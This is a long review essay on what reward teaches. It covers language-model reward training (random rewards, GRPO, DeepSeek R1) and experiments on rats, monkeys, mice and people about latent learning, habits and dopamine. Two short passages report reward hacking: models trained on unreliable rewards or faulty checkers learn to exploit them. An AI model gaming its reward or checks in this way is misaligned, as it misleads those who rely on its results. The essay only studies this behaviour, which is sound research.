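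The reward for correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which took place after the training data cutoffs of all these models, so its problems could not have been in their training data. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Much like a placebo in a drug trial, the random reward shows how much of an improvement has nothing to do with the information in the reward. On older problems, this accounted for most of the improvement in one family of models.

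### Habits that have to come first

The differences between Qwen and Llama suggest that the effect of reward training depends on what a model already does. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four habits that help: checking a result, going back after a mistake, dividing a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the desired answer. A model that showed these habits in its early attempts improved through reward, and one that lacked them could still improve a good deal if researchers first trained it on a few examples of them. Because adding the habits changed the outcome, this experiment is better evidence than a comparison between existing models, which differ in many other ways.

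Even before reward training, a base model can show the self-correction that DeepSeek saw spreading through R1-Zero's answers. In one of Yue's test questions, the model had to work out how many of a town's 900 residents owned all four of a set of items, given how many owned each item and how many owned exactly two or exactly three. The Qwen base model's first calculation gave a negative number of people. It rejected this as impossible and started again, reached an equation that was plainly false, then tried a third approach and got the right answer, 73. Yue's team picked this solution out of 2,048 attempts at the hardest questions, so it doesn't show how often the model corrects itself.

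Whether a model learns bad habits also depends on the starting model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model that never produces the wrong answer that a faulty checker would accept cannot learn to exploit the checker. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models on random rewards to measure how much they can improve without any information about which answers are right. Two starting models changed by different amounts even when they received identical attempts and identical random rewards. Training on strings of random tokens also gave sharply different results depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem.

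These findings are consistent with how GRPO works, since it can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. If a useful habit is missing, a few demonstrations can introduce it, and reward can then make it common. The four habits suit mathematics, however, and *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* leaves open which habits matter for programming, games or creative writing.

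### How much information a reward carries

LeCun's comparison of reward to the cherry on a cake rested on a count of bits, and one can make the same count for language models. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, about 0.14 when it is 2% and about 0.01 when it is one in a thousand. The amount does not grow with the length of the attempt. A model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and find out only that the answer at the end was wrong.

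Most of what a model like R1-Zero has learned cannot have come from reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The rewards for correct answers therefore carried at most 5.3 million bits (about 0.7 megabytes), and the rewards for layout could at most have doubled that. If each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining supplied only one bit, pretraining provided about 2.8 million times as much information as the rewards for correctness. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated about 210 billion tokens during reward training, or 1.4% of the number used in pretraining.

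The number of bits that reward supplies is a weaker guide to what the model can do with its knowledge. Choosing one approach out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, and if the right choice applies to thousands of problems, those 10 bits may be more useful than a million that describe the wording of web pages. In practice, training needs far more than this minimum, because bad reasoning can lead to a right answer and each reward strengthens useful and useless tokens alike. Still, the small number of bits is no obstacle if reward mainly selects among habits the model already has, though it would be a serious one if reward had to build up a new branch of mathematics.

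AlphaGo Zero received only about one bit of reward per game, which seems to make Go a counterexample, but its network also learned from the search's move probabilities, which carried information from computation as well as from the result of the game. R1-Zero had no such search and received only a reward at the end of each attempt. An agent that runs its own program and reads the error messages would get much more than one bit from each attempt, though most of that information would come from observation rather than reward.

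Pretrained models can make some use of rewards without further training. In *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Song, Moeini and colleagues had a model repeatedly attempt tasks such as combining four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. They put its earlier attempts into the prompt, each with a number labelled "Reward", and the answers improved from round to round. Since the rewards changed only the prompt and not the network, the improvement must have used abilities the network already had. The rewards were also necessary, because they indicated which earlier attempts were worth building on, and performance dropped when the researchers left them out.

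### Where new abilities are most likely

DeepSeek's two finished models give an idea of which tasks benefit most. The company built both V3, its ordinary chat model, and R1 from the same base model, but R1 had far more training in reasoning:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
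| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% |

R1 also learned from extra demonstrations, so reward was not the only difference. But we would expect this pattern if reward improves how a model uses its knowledge more than it adds to that knowledge. A model that has never read a poet's date of birth can't work it out, and rewarding correct guesses would teach it one date at a time.

The table also leaves out tasks that are hard to score. Guo and colleagues say that nobody has a reliable automatic reward for good writing, and that a model trained for long on an unreliable one will find ways to exploit it. For such tasks they relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of reward training. Testing each attempt at a software engineering task took so long that they did little reward training on those tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than V3.

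For short problems with checkable answers, the evidence so far favours the view that reward mostly makes models use their existing abilities more often. Yue's comparisons support this directly, and the experiments with random rewards and with reasoning habits indicate that the base model largely determines what reward can achieve. The newest work on random rewards, from October 2026, does not change this conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* warns that any reward can look useful on a test older than the model.

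The distinction between a new ability and a more frequent one becomes less clear in long tasks, because it depends on how many tries one allows. Suppose a task has 40 steps, all of which have to go right, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. If reward training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but no feasible number of tries would have revealed that it could do the whole task. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that with enough tries even random tokens would produce a correct solution.

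A model could not learn the 40-step task from a reward at the end, because it would never receive one. It would first have to become reliable on shorter tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems) can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. This is plausible because problems the model sometimes solves can prepare it for problems it has never solved.

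A convincing test would use problems written after the base model was trained, and only those the base model fails to solve in, say, 10,000 attempts. Researchers would then train the model with reward on easier problems and see whether it could solve the hard ones in a few tries. They would also need to test the base model on each step of the hard problems separately. If the base model could already do every step, reward training would have made it reliable at combining many skills it already had. If the base model failed some steps even with many tries, reward training would have taught it something pretraining had not.

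## What animals learn that reward did not teach

Language models acquire most of their knowledge before they receive any reward. Long before such models existed, psychologists argued about whether the same is true of rats. Edward Tolman believed that rats learn a map of a maze and use it to get what they want. He objected that the usual behaviourist theory, in which reward strengthens connections between stimuli and responses, turned the animal into a telephone switchboard. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts how he caricatured his opponents' rat as one that responds more and more "helplessly" to whatever stimuli it meets.

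### A maze without food

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions. At each junction, one turn led onward and the other to a dead end. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found no food for ten days, then found it from day 11 onwards. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that by day 12, after a single meal, the third group was doing as well as the rats that had eaten every day. According to Ormrod (2008), the third group even did better.

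Food alone could not have taught the late-fed rats the route so quickly. If they updated their estimates one step at a time, as on the five-state chain, the first meal would have changed only the estimate for the last junction. Crediting a whole run at once would have been faster, but the rats fed every day could have learned that way too, and they needed many meals to reach the same standard. The late-fed rats must have learned much about the maze before it contained any food, which psychologists call latent learning.

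However, the rats did get some reward during the ten days. Rats that never found food also improved a little, and *Tell me why* attributes this to the small reward of getting out of the maze. The experiment cannot rule out the possibility that this reward slowly built up the right connections and that food only gave the rats a reason to hurry. Clark Hull, the leading stimulus–response theorist, later revised his theory along these lines, so that the size of a reward affected how vigorously an animal performed but not how strongly it learned.

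What rats learn without food also depends on how they explore. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an older experiment in which some rats' unrewarded runs always ended where food would later appear. Other rats explored for just as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned the route to food faster than rats that had never explored, and the first group learned it fastest. In a pool with a hidden platform, rats used to a platform in the wrong place were at first slower than newcomers to find the right one, but they soon did better than the newcomers once they had found it.

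Tolman's bolder claim, that rats can use their maps to take shortcuts, has held up less well than latent learning. In 1946 he and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. Many rats took a path that pointed towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, covers 46 attempts to repeat the result, of which only a few succeeded. It does not reject cognitive maps, which other evidence supports. Latent learning also requires less knowledge than taking a shortcut, since a rat can know which turns lead where without knowing the direction of the food across ground it has never crossed.

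### Which cues go with which harms

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested what rats learn from different outcomes. The rats drank sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Some then received electric shocks, while others became ill, for example from X-rays. Garcia and Koelling then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and noise but drank the sweet water, and rats that had been ill did the opposite.

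This result is awkward for the theory that Rescorla and Wagner proposed a few years later, in which the strength $V$ of a prediction changes by

$$\Delta V = \alpha_{\text{cue}}\,\beta_{\text{outcome}}\,(\lambda - V)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the maximum associative strength that the outcome can support, $\alpha$ depends on how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ depends on the outcome. If rats learn more about taste than about light when illness follows, then $\alpha_{\text{taste}}$ must be larger than $\alpha_{\text{light}}$. But then they should also learn more about taste when a shock follows, and they don't. The theory needs a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome.

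Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, some because it used too many treatments and others because it used too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found that shock made rats avoid a size and illness made them avoid a taste. The review *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the original experiment lacked important controls. It did not rule out, for instance, that illness makes rats wary of any strong taste, even one they had not tasted before falling ill. Later experiments added these controls, though nearly all came from the laboratory of the review's author.

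Garcia and Koelling's result is evidence against a learner that can associate any cue with any outcome equally easily. The rats still learned from outcomes, because a rat that never fell ill would have no reason to avoid the sweet water. A prediction-error learner would behave like these rats if it were born with a learning rate of, say, 0.5 for taste and illness and 0.05 for light and illness. Those rates would have to come from evolution, which supports Zador's view that much of what animals know comes from their genes.

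### Pigs that stopped earning their food

Keller and Marian Breland worked with Skinner, then set up a business training animals for fairs, shop displays and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes their failures.

Trainers rewarded pigs with food for carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins per reward. At first a pig did this quickly. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon that had learned to pick up one coin would not let go when given two, and spent minutes rubbing them together.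 About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide started dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The Brelands had never rewarded their animals for these behaviours, but they still displaced the behaviours that had been rewarded. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift".

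Their examples are anecdotes, with no control groups and few counts, from a time when they were trying to put on a show. But in 1969 David and Harriet Williams found something similar under controlled conditions. Their pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled food, even though each peck cancelled the food.

No learner whose only reward is food should behave like this, whether or not it has a map. Someone defending the reward explanation could say that rooting is itself rewarding for a pig, but would then need evidence for that reward apart from the rooting. A better explanation is that the coin comes to predict food, and that pigs have an inborn tendency to root at whatever predicts food. This would explain why the problem developed only after weeks of successful training and why hunger made it worse. On this account, the pig learns the coin's value from reward, but evolution has fixed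 how it responds to the coin. Breland and Breland also still accepted conditioning, but rejected the assumptions that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species are unimportant, and that every response is about equally easy to attach to every stimulus.

### Spoiling the food

The maze results did not show whether rats know what their actions lead to or have only acquired a tendency to act. The standard test comes from Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats could earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. With no lever present, the experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the lever was returned but no longer produced food, rats averse to the earned food pressed it less than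 rats averse to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general could not explain the difference.

Suppose a rat presses a lever for a pellet, goes to the food tray and eats it, and that eating has a value of 1. After training without discounting, a model-free learner and a planner both give the lever press a value of about 1. Illness then lowers the value of eating the pellet to 0. The planner works backwards from eating and lowers the values of going to the tray and pressing to 0 as well. The model-free learner has stored only the number 1 for pressing, with no record of the outcome that produced it. To correct that number, it would have to press, receive a pellet and find that pellets are now bad. The test withholds pellets to prevent this. The learner may still press less and less because no food arrives, but it would do so whichever food had made it ill.

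In a further version of the experiment, rats press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and the experimenter then makes only one of the foods unappealing. The rats mostly give up the action that used to produce that food, so they must know which action produces which food. Hull's theory could explain the earlier result as a general loss of motivation, but that would make the rats work less at both actions.

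The result changes after long training. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once he had spoiled the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 had formed a habit and kept pressing as before. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), point out two exceptions. Rats that have learned two actions for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Going to the food tray, which happens closer to the meal than the lever press, apparently stays sensitive too, although in the experiment they cite the effect was significant only after pooling several groups of rats.

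The results from moderately trained rats therefore refute the view that model-free learning fully explains rewarded behaviour, though the habits of overtrained rats are evidence against the view that animals always plan. Damage to different brain regions disrupts each kind of control separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, never form the habit, however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, keep pressing for spoiled food even after moderate training.

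### Two systems that share control

Daw and colleagues explain this pattern with two reinforcement learning systems that work in parallel, a model-free one that stores values and a model-based one that searches through the possible consequences of each action. If $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the animal from state $s$ to state $s'$, the search computes

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

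working back from the final states, whose values depend on how much the animal currently wants each food.

For each action, the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain about the value. The search system makes better use of scarce experience, because a single observation immediately affects the value of every action that could lead there. Stored values need more experience, but looking one up is easy. Search is laborious and error-prone, and Daw and colleagues assume that each additional step of it adds some noise. Some invented figures for the uncertainty, measured as a variance, show what follows:

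| Action | Search | Stored value | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early in training | 0.020 | 0.040 | Search |
| Lever press, late in training | 0.010 | 0.008 | Stored value |
| Going to the tray, late in training | 0.006 | 0.008 | Search |

Search still controls going to the tray because that action is one step closer to the food, which makes the search shorter. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience with each, so the stored values remain unreliable for longer. Daw and colleagues reproduced both exceptions in simulations.

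Daw and colleagues knew these results before they built the model, and they aimed to explain the overall pattern rather than to match the rats' rates of pressing. Their explanation also depends heavily on the noise they added to search, because with unlimited computing power search would always be at least as good as habit, and the brain would have no use for habits. It is therefore important that the theory also makes a testable prediction. Some actions respond to devaluation only if the rat has tasted the food since it was devalued. This is not true of every change in need, since rats short of salt for the first time immediately seek out a salty taste they have always disliked. The usual explanation is that the rat has to learn the food's new value by tasting it. Daw and colleagues think that tasting mainly makes the search system more certain, which lets it take over from the habit system.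 If they are right, rats whose habit system no longer works should respond to devaluation without tasting the food first.

### The two-step task

Researchers cannot use the poisoned-food test on people, so in 2011 Daw and others devised one that uses a changing environment instead. A participant first chooses between two symbols. The left one might lead to a pink room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, while the right one does the reverse. In the room, the participant makes another choice and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the participant always has something to learn.

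The informative trials are the ones with a rare transition. Suppose both rooms seem to be worth 0.5, and a participant picks left, ends up in the blue room and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of left, the action that came before the win, and tends to repeat it. A planner raises the value of the blue room, say to 0.6, and works out that

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$$
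$$Q(\text{right}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

The planner therefore tends to switch to right, which is the better way to reach the blue room. After a rare transition without a win, the planner tends to repeat its choice and the other learner tends to switch. Common transitions don't distinguish the two, because both learners then tend to repeat a choice that won and abandon one that lost.

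Daw's participants showed a mixture of the two patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice after either kind of transition, but the effect was smaller after a rare one. Many later studies found the same mixture, and researchers took it as evidence that people use both kinds of learning at once.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare suspected that the participants had misunderstood the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), they gave 45 people instructions as a story that explained the rare transitions. In one version, the participants flew on magic carpets, which the wind could force to land in the wrong place. Their full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), reports that people given the more detailed instructions behaved mainly as planners and showed little or no sign of model-free learning.

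The paper also shows that someone who plans with a wrong model can look partly model-free. Suppose a participant calculates the two values above correctly but also believes that symbols can be lucky. Having just won with left, she adds 0.1 to its value, bringing it to 0.63, and chooses it again over the other symbol, which is worth 0.57. A researcher looking only at her choices would detect a model-free influence. The researcher might not be wrong, because treating a symbol as lucky after it has just won is very close to storing a value for it. The change in instructions is better evidence, because explaining how the task works gave people no reward history but still removed most of the apparent model-free learning.

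More recent work retains the idea of two strategies. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn which strategy suits their environment, and concluded that the environment's demands guide the balance between strategies. This fits the idea that the brain arbitrates between two systems. But people may also work harder to understand a task when a correct model brings more reward, and the resulting better model could produce the same shift with only one system.

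Feher da Silva and Hare's results weaken the evidence for model-free learning in humans but not in rats, whose habits persist after the reward is devalued and depend on a particular part of the brain. A few hundred choices may also be too few to form a habit. If anything, the new findings suggest that planning matters more in people than the original experiment indicated, which makes it more important to decide how a reward theory should treat planning.

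### Whether a learned map is an extension or a concession

Defenders of reinforcement learning accept that model-free learning is not enough. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, write that it offers "only an incomplete picture" of how the brain controls action, so they add model-based learning. Loosemore would say that the behaviourists did the same thing when they gave the animal a memory to review, and that the map now explains the behaviour.

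Sutton and Barto's broad definition makes this an extension almost automatically. A less verbal argument is that the methods developed for reward also turn out to work for learning maps. In a successor representation, the agent learns how often it can expect to visit each state $s'$ after state $s$, with later visits counting for less. It corrects its estimate $M$ using

$$M(S_t,s') \leftarrow M(S_t,s') + \alpha\,[\mathbb{1}(S_t=s') + \gamma M(S_{t+1},s') - M(S_t,s')]$$

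The term $\mathbb{1}(S_t=s')$ is 1 if the agent is now in $s'$ and 0 otherwise. This is the update for values with a visit in the place of the reward. Values come later, when there is something to want:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that has often walked through a chain of five states, A to E, will have learned that $M(A,E) = 0.9^4$, or about 0.66. If it then discovers that E brings a reward of 1, the value of A becomes about 0.66 without another run.

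Menezes and colleagues trained simulated agents of this kind in a copy of Tolman's maze and in an open square. After 50 runs without reward, the agents learned to reach the goal faster than agents that had received a reward from the start. They also gained most from exploration that ended at the future goal, as the real rats had. The results matched partly because the designers made the agents replay extra memories of staying at the goal, to stand in for the time rats spend shut in the goal box.

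The successor representation extends reinforcement learning by showing that a brain could learn a map with much the same machinery it uses to learn values. But the critics are right that the agent learned nothing about the maze from reward. In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, food changed the rats' behaviour within a day by giving them a goal, although they had already learned most of what they needed to know. This rules out the claim that reward teaches animals how to behave, but not the claim that their behaviour serves reward.

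Further experiments could show whether reward also affects what animals include in their maps. If rats learned the layout around a feeding place better than the layout around an empty place they had visited just as often, reward would be influencing what they learn. If they learned both equally well, mapping would be a separate process, and reward would affect only how they use the map. Blocking a passage can also reveal what kind of map an animal has. An agent with a successor representation has stored how often it used to reach each place, so it has to relearn those numbers by moving through the altered maze, whereas a planner does not.

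## Whether human choice and dopamine follow reward prediction

The two-system account of habits and planning assumes that part of the brain stores values and corrects them using reward prediction errors. Dopamine recordings from monkeys are the best-known evidence for this. But a brain can contain a signal that looks like a prediction error without using it for most choices, so researchers have also tested whether stored values predict what people choose.

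### Three firing patterns

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of monkeys' dopamine neurons with the prediction error from reinforcement learning. Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Before training, the monkey predicts nothing. After training, the light leads it to predict 1. Without discounting, the errors at the moment when the juice is due are:

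| Situation | Predicted | Received | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising juice | 0 | 1 | 1 | Burst of firing |
| Predicted juice | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Predicted juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 | Firing drops below its usual rate |

After training, the light also produces a prediction error of 1, because the monkey could not predict the light and its expectation of juice suddenly rises from 0 to 1. The neurons fire then too. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* points out that the neurons therefore track the prediction error and not the reward itself, since the same juice produces a burst when the monkey does not expect it and nothing when it does.

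Many later experiments found the same patterns. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites more than twenty studies of monkeys. Researchers have also begun to work out how the brain does the subtraction. According to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a team led by Naoshige Uchida at Harvard reported that a circuit of just two types of neurons is central to this subtraction in mice. When the article was published, the team had released the work only as a preprint and a conference talk.

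The match with the theory is impressive, but a different calculation could produce the same three patterns. The recordings also do not show how much of an animal's behaviour depends on the values these errors would train.

### Predicting 600,000 choices

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues tested how well stored values account for human choices. On each trial, a participant pressed one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points. Each key's payoff drifted over the 150 trials of a block, so the best key could change. The final data set contained 617,871 trials from 862 people.

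The team fitted several models to most of the participants, then tested how well each predicted the choices of the rest. This prevented complicated models from scoring best just by overfitting the data. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best classic reinforcement learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Update can also depend on the values of the other keys | 65.4% |
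| Update can depend on a separate memory of past trials | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The classic model keeps one value for each key. When a key is chosen, its value moves a fraction of the way (the learning rate) towards the payoff, while the values of the other keys gradually return to their starting level. A separate term accounts for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last key. In the second model, small neural networks replaced these equations and could learn any update rule that used the same inputs. The rule they learned was very close to the original and predicted choices almost no better. The usual rule was therefore about as good as any rule of its kind, and the problem had to be the model's limited memory.

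Letting the values of the other keys affect the update closed more than half of the gap. This makes sense, because winning 50 points means something different to a person who expects 90 from another key than to one who expects 10. Separating memory from value closed the rest. In the classic model, a key's value both summarises the past and determines the next choice. In the new model, values determined choices, and a separate memory affected choices only indirectly, by changing how the model converted the next reward into a value.

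Eckstein and colleagues found that this model did not compute reward prediction errors. It assigned a key a high value after a large reward and a low value after a small one, without using the key's previous value. Its memory determined how strongly it reacted to differences between rewards. Part of the memory tracked the last few rewards and part tracked the whole history, so the same reward could produce very different values depending on what had come before. Earlier rewards could have this effect for several dozen trials.

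People were also more likely to stay with a key whose payoff had just risen than with one whose payoff had just fallen, as if they expected the rise to continue. The classic model predicts the opposite. Suppose a key starts with a value of 50 and the learning rate is 0.5. If it pays 40 and then 60, its value ends at 52.5. If it pays 80 and then 60, its value ends at 62.5, so the model is more likely to choose it again after the fall. People also tended to press one key many times in a row, then briefly try all four in turn. The memory model came closest to reproducing these patterns.

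*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* used automatically discovered programs to study human choices in a four-key task of this kind. In the simplified program, the latest reward replaced the old value of the chosen key, while the values of the other keys moved towards an average of recent rewards. Replacing a value is the same as updating it with a learning rate of 1, so this part of the program is close to standard reinforcement learning, but it does not build up a long record of each key's rewards.

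These results are evidence against the claim that people choose by slowly averaging rewards, but they do not show that reward is unimportant. If the unrestricted network marks the limit of what anyone could predict from these data, the classic model achieved about 82% of the possible improvement over chance: $(60.6-25)/(68.3-25)$. Some of that improvement came from the model's tendency to repeat keys regardless of reward. Larger rewards also produced higher values in the memory model.

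Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to all participants. A flexible network can work out from someone's early choices what sort of player they are, so some of its advantage might come from this rather than from a better account of learning. Further analyses indicated that this could not explain the main result, though it may have contributed. Participants also earned the same hourly pay whatever they scored, so the "reward" was only a number on a screen.

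### Working memory and repetition

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reached a similar conclusion by examining people's mistakes. Participants saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. Each set contained two to six pictures. With two or three, participants could hold most of the answers in working memory, which stores a small amount of information for a short time. With six, they forgot more and had to rely on a slower process.

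Researchers had usually assumed that this slower process was reinforcement learning. Collins tested this by looking at which of the two wrong keys people pressed when they made a mistake. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture of a tiger, and someone has wrongly pressed key 1 three times and key 3 once. A learner that lowers the value of unrewarded actions should value key 1 less than key 3, so any further mistake should usually be key 3.

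With few pictures, people tended to avoid the mistakes they had made most often. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets, when people made mistakes late in learning, they tended to repeat the wrong key they had pressed more often. They were still learning the right answers, so they can't simply have been pressing keys at random.

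A reward learner that learns from successes but not from failures would not fully explain this. It would have no preference between two keys that had never earned a reward. But people still remember some of their recent failures, even with six pictures, and working memory would make them avoid those keys. For that avoidance to disappear overall, the slower process has to favour the keys that failed.

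Collins found that the data fit better with a habit process, which simply strengthens whatever the person does. Pressing key 1 for the tiger makes the person more likely to press it for the tiger next time, whether or not it was correct. In the example above, habit favours key 1 because the person has pressed it three times, while working memory favours avoiding it. When memory is overloaded, the two influences roughly cancel. Working memory plus habit fitted better than working memory plus reinforcement learning in all six data sets that used this task. The result was the same in a seventh, which used a version where the correct key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. Together the data sets covered 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia.

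It may seem strange that a process that ignores outcomes could help anyone learn. On its own, it can't. But suppose that a person chooses between two keys, and that working memory makes half the choices and picks the better key 90% of the time. Habit makes the other half and picks each key as often as the person pressed it in the previous block. At first, habit has no preference, so the person picks the better key

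$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

of the time. In the next block, habit copies this 70%, and the total rises to $0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80$. After that it rises to 0.85 and then towards 0.90. A researcher who saw only the choices would find a gradual improvement, much like that of a learner correcting its values after every reward. By the end, habit would choose well even without help from working memory, although it had never registered a single reward.

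Collins found the same thing in simulations. The simulations also explain why earlier experiments may have missed the difference. Many of them offered only two options, and with only one wrong answer, an experiment can't show which mistakes a person avoids.

The idea that habits come from repetition is older than this experiment, and Collins compares her model to an earlier one called "habits without value". That earlier model gives a different explanation of why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for spoiled food. In the two-system account, the rat keeps pressing because its stored value for pressing is out of date. In the earlier model, habits have no values, and the rat presses because it has pressed so often before. Both explanations predict that the rat will keep pressing immediately after the food is spoiled, but they differ on how the habit is broken. An out-of-date value falls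 with each disappointing result, while a pure habit grows stronger with every press until some other process makes the animal do something else.

Whether Collins has shown that people learn without reinforcement learning depends on how the term is defined. She argues that working memory doesn't qualify because it forgets too quickly and holds too little, and that habit doesn't qualify because it ignores reward. But her working memory process uses feedback to change behaviour, which is enough under Sutton and Barto's broad definition. Her results count against one method, in which the brain slowly builds up a value for each action, but they don't show that people would have learned the same answers without feedback.

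She also acknowledges that a model with all three processes can reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fits less well overall. Each picture appeared only 10 to 15 times, so slow value learning may have been hard to detect. Participants also knew that every picture had a fixed correct key, which made remembering the answers an obvious strategy. Neither condition holds for someone learning over several years which colleagues to trust.

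### A dopamine signal for actions

If habits grow through repetition, the brain needs a way to strengthen actions regardless of their value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a possible mechanism in mice. The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to a left or right port for a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine.

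In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved largely as the reward prediction theory requires. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when the mouse turned towards the opposite side of its body and barely responded to reward. The team proposed that this second signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse does and what it was expected to do in that situation. For the action taken, one can write this as

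$$\delta_{\text{action}} = 1 - P(a \mid s)$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. If the brain gives a left turn a probability of 0.5 after low tones, the error for turning left is 0.5. After many repetitions the probability might be 0.9 and the error only 0.1.

The recordings fit this idea. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal, because the noise did not predict that movement. Giving more or less reward than usual did not significantly change the signal.

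Greenstreet and colleagues also tested whether the signal drives learning by using light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. The stimulation did not change the choice on the trial in which it occurred, but over a session the mice became biased towards the stimulated side. The results were reversed in a task without sounds to guide the choice, where releasing dopamine in the ventral striatum made mice prefer the stimulated port and releasing it in the tail did not. Dopamine therefore seems to drive different kinds of learning in the two areas.

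In the team's computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors never learned the task, because it kept repeating its random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors learned it, and one with both learned it faster. This is close to the arrangement Collins proposed, except that reward prediction errors fill the role she gave to working memory. The real mice also followed the order of events in the model. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and a more consistent effect once the mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

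The finding means that reward prediction errors do not directly explain habits, at least in this task, though mice still use them to learn which actions are worth repeating. It is less clear that the tail of the striatum serves mainly to form habits, because dopamine there also responds to threats such as loud noises or puffs of air. The team observed these responses in the same mice and suggests that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

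Dopamine also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral cues went together, before any of the cues had been linked with food. Dopamine followed errors in predicting these cues as well as errors in predicting reward. The same prediction-error signal might therefore help animals learn maps, of the kind Tolman's maze experiments suggested, as well as values.

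### Learning backwards from reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine does not carry reward prediction errors, even in the part of the ventral striatum where it had seemed most likely to do so. They proposed that an animal that receives a reward looks back through its memory for what caused it. In their model, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine indicates that an event is worth explaining in this way.

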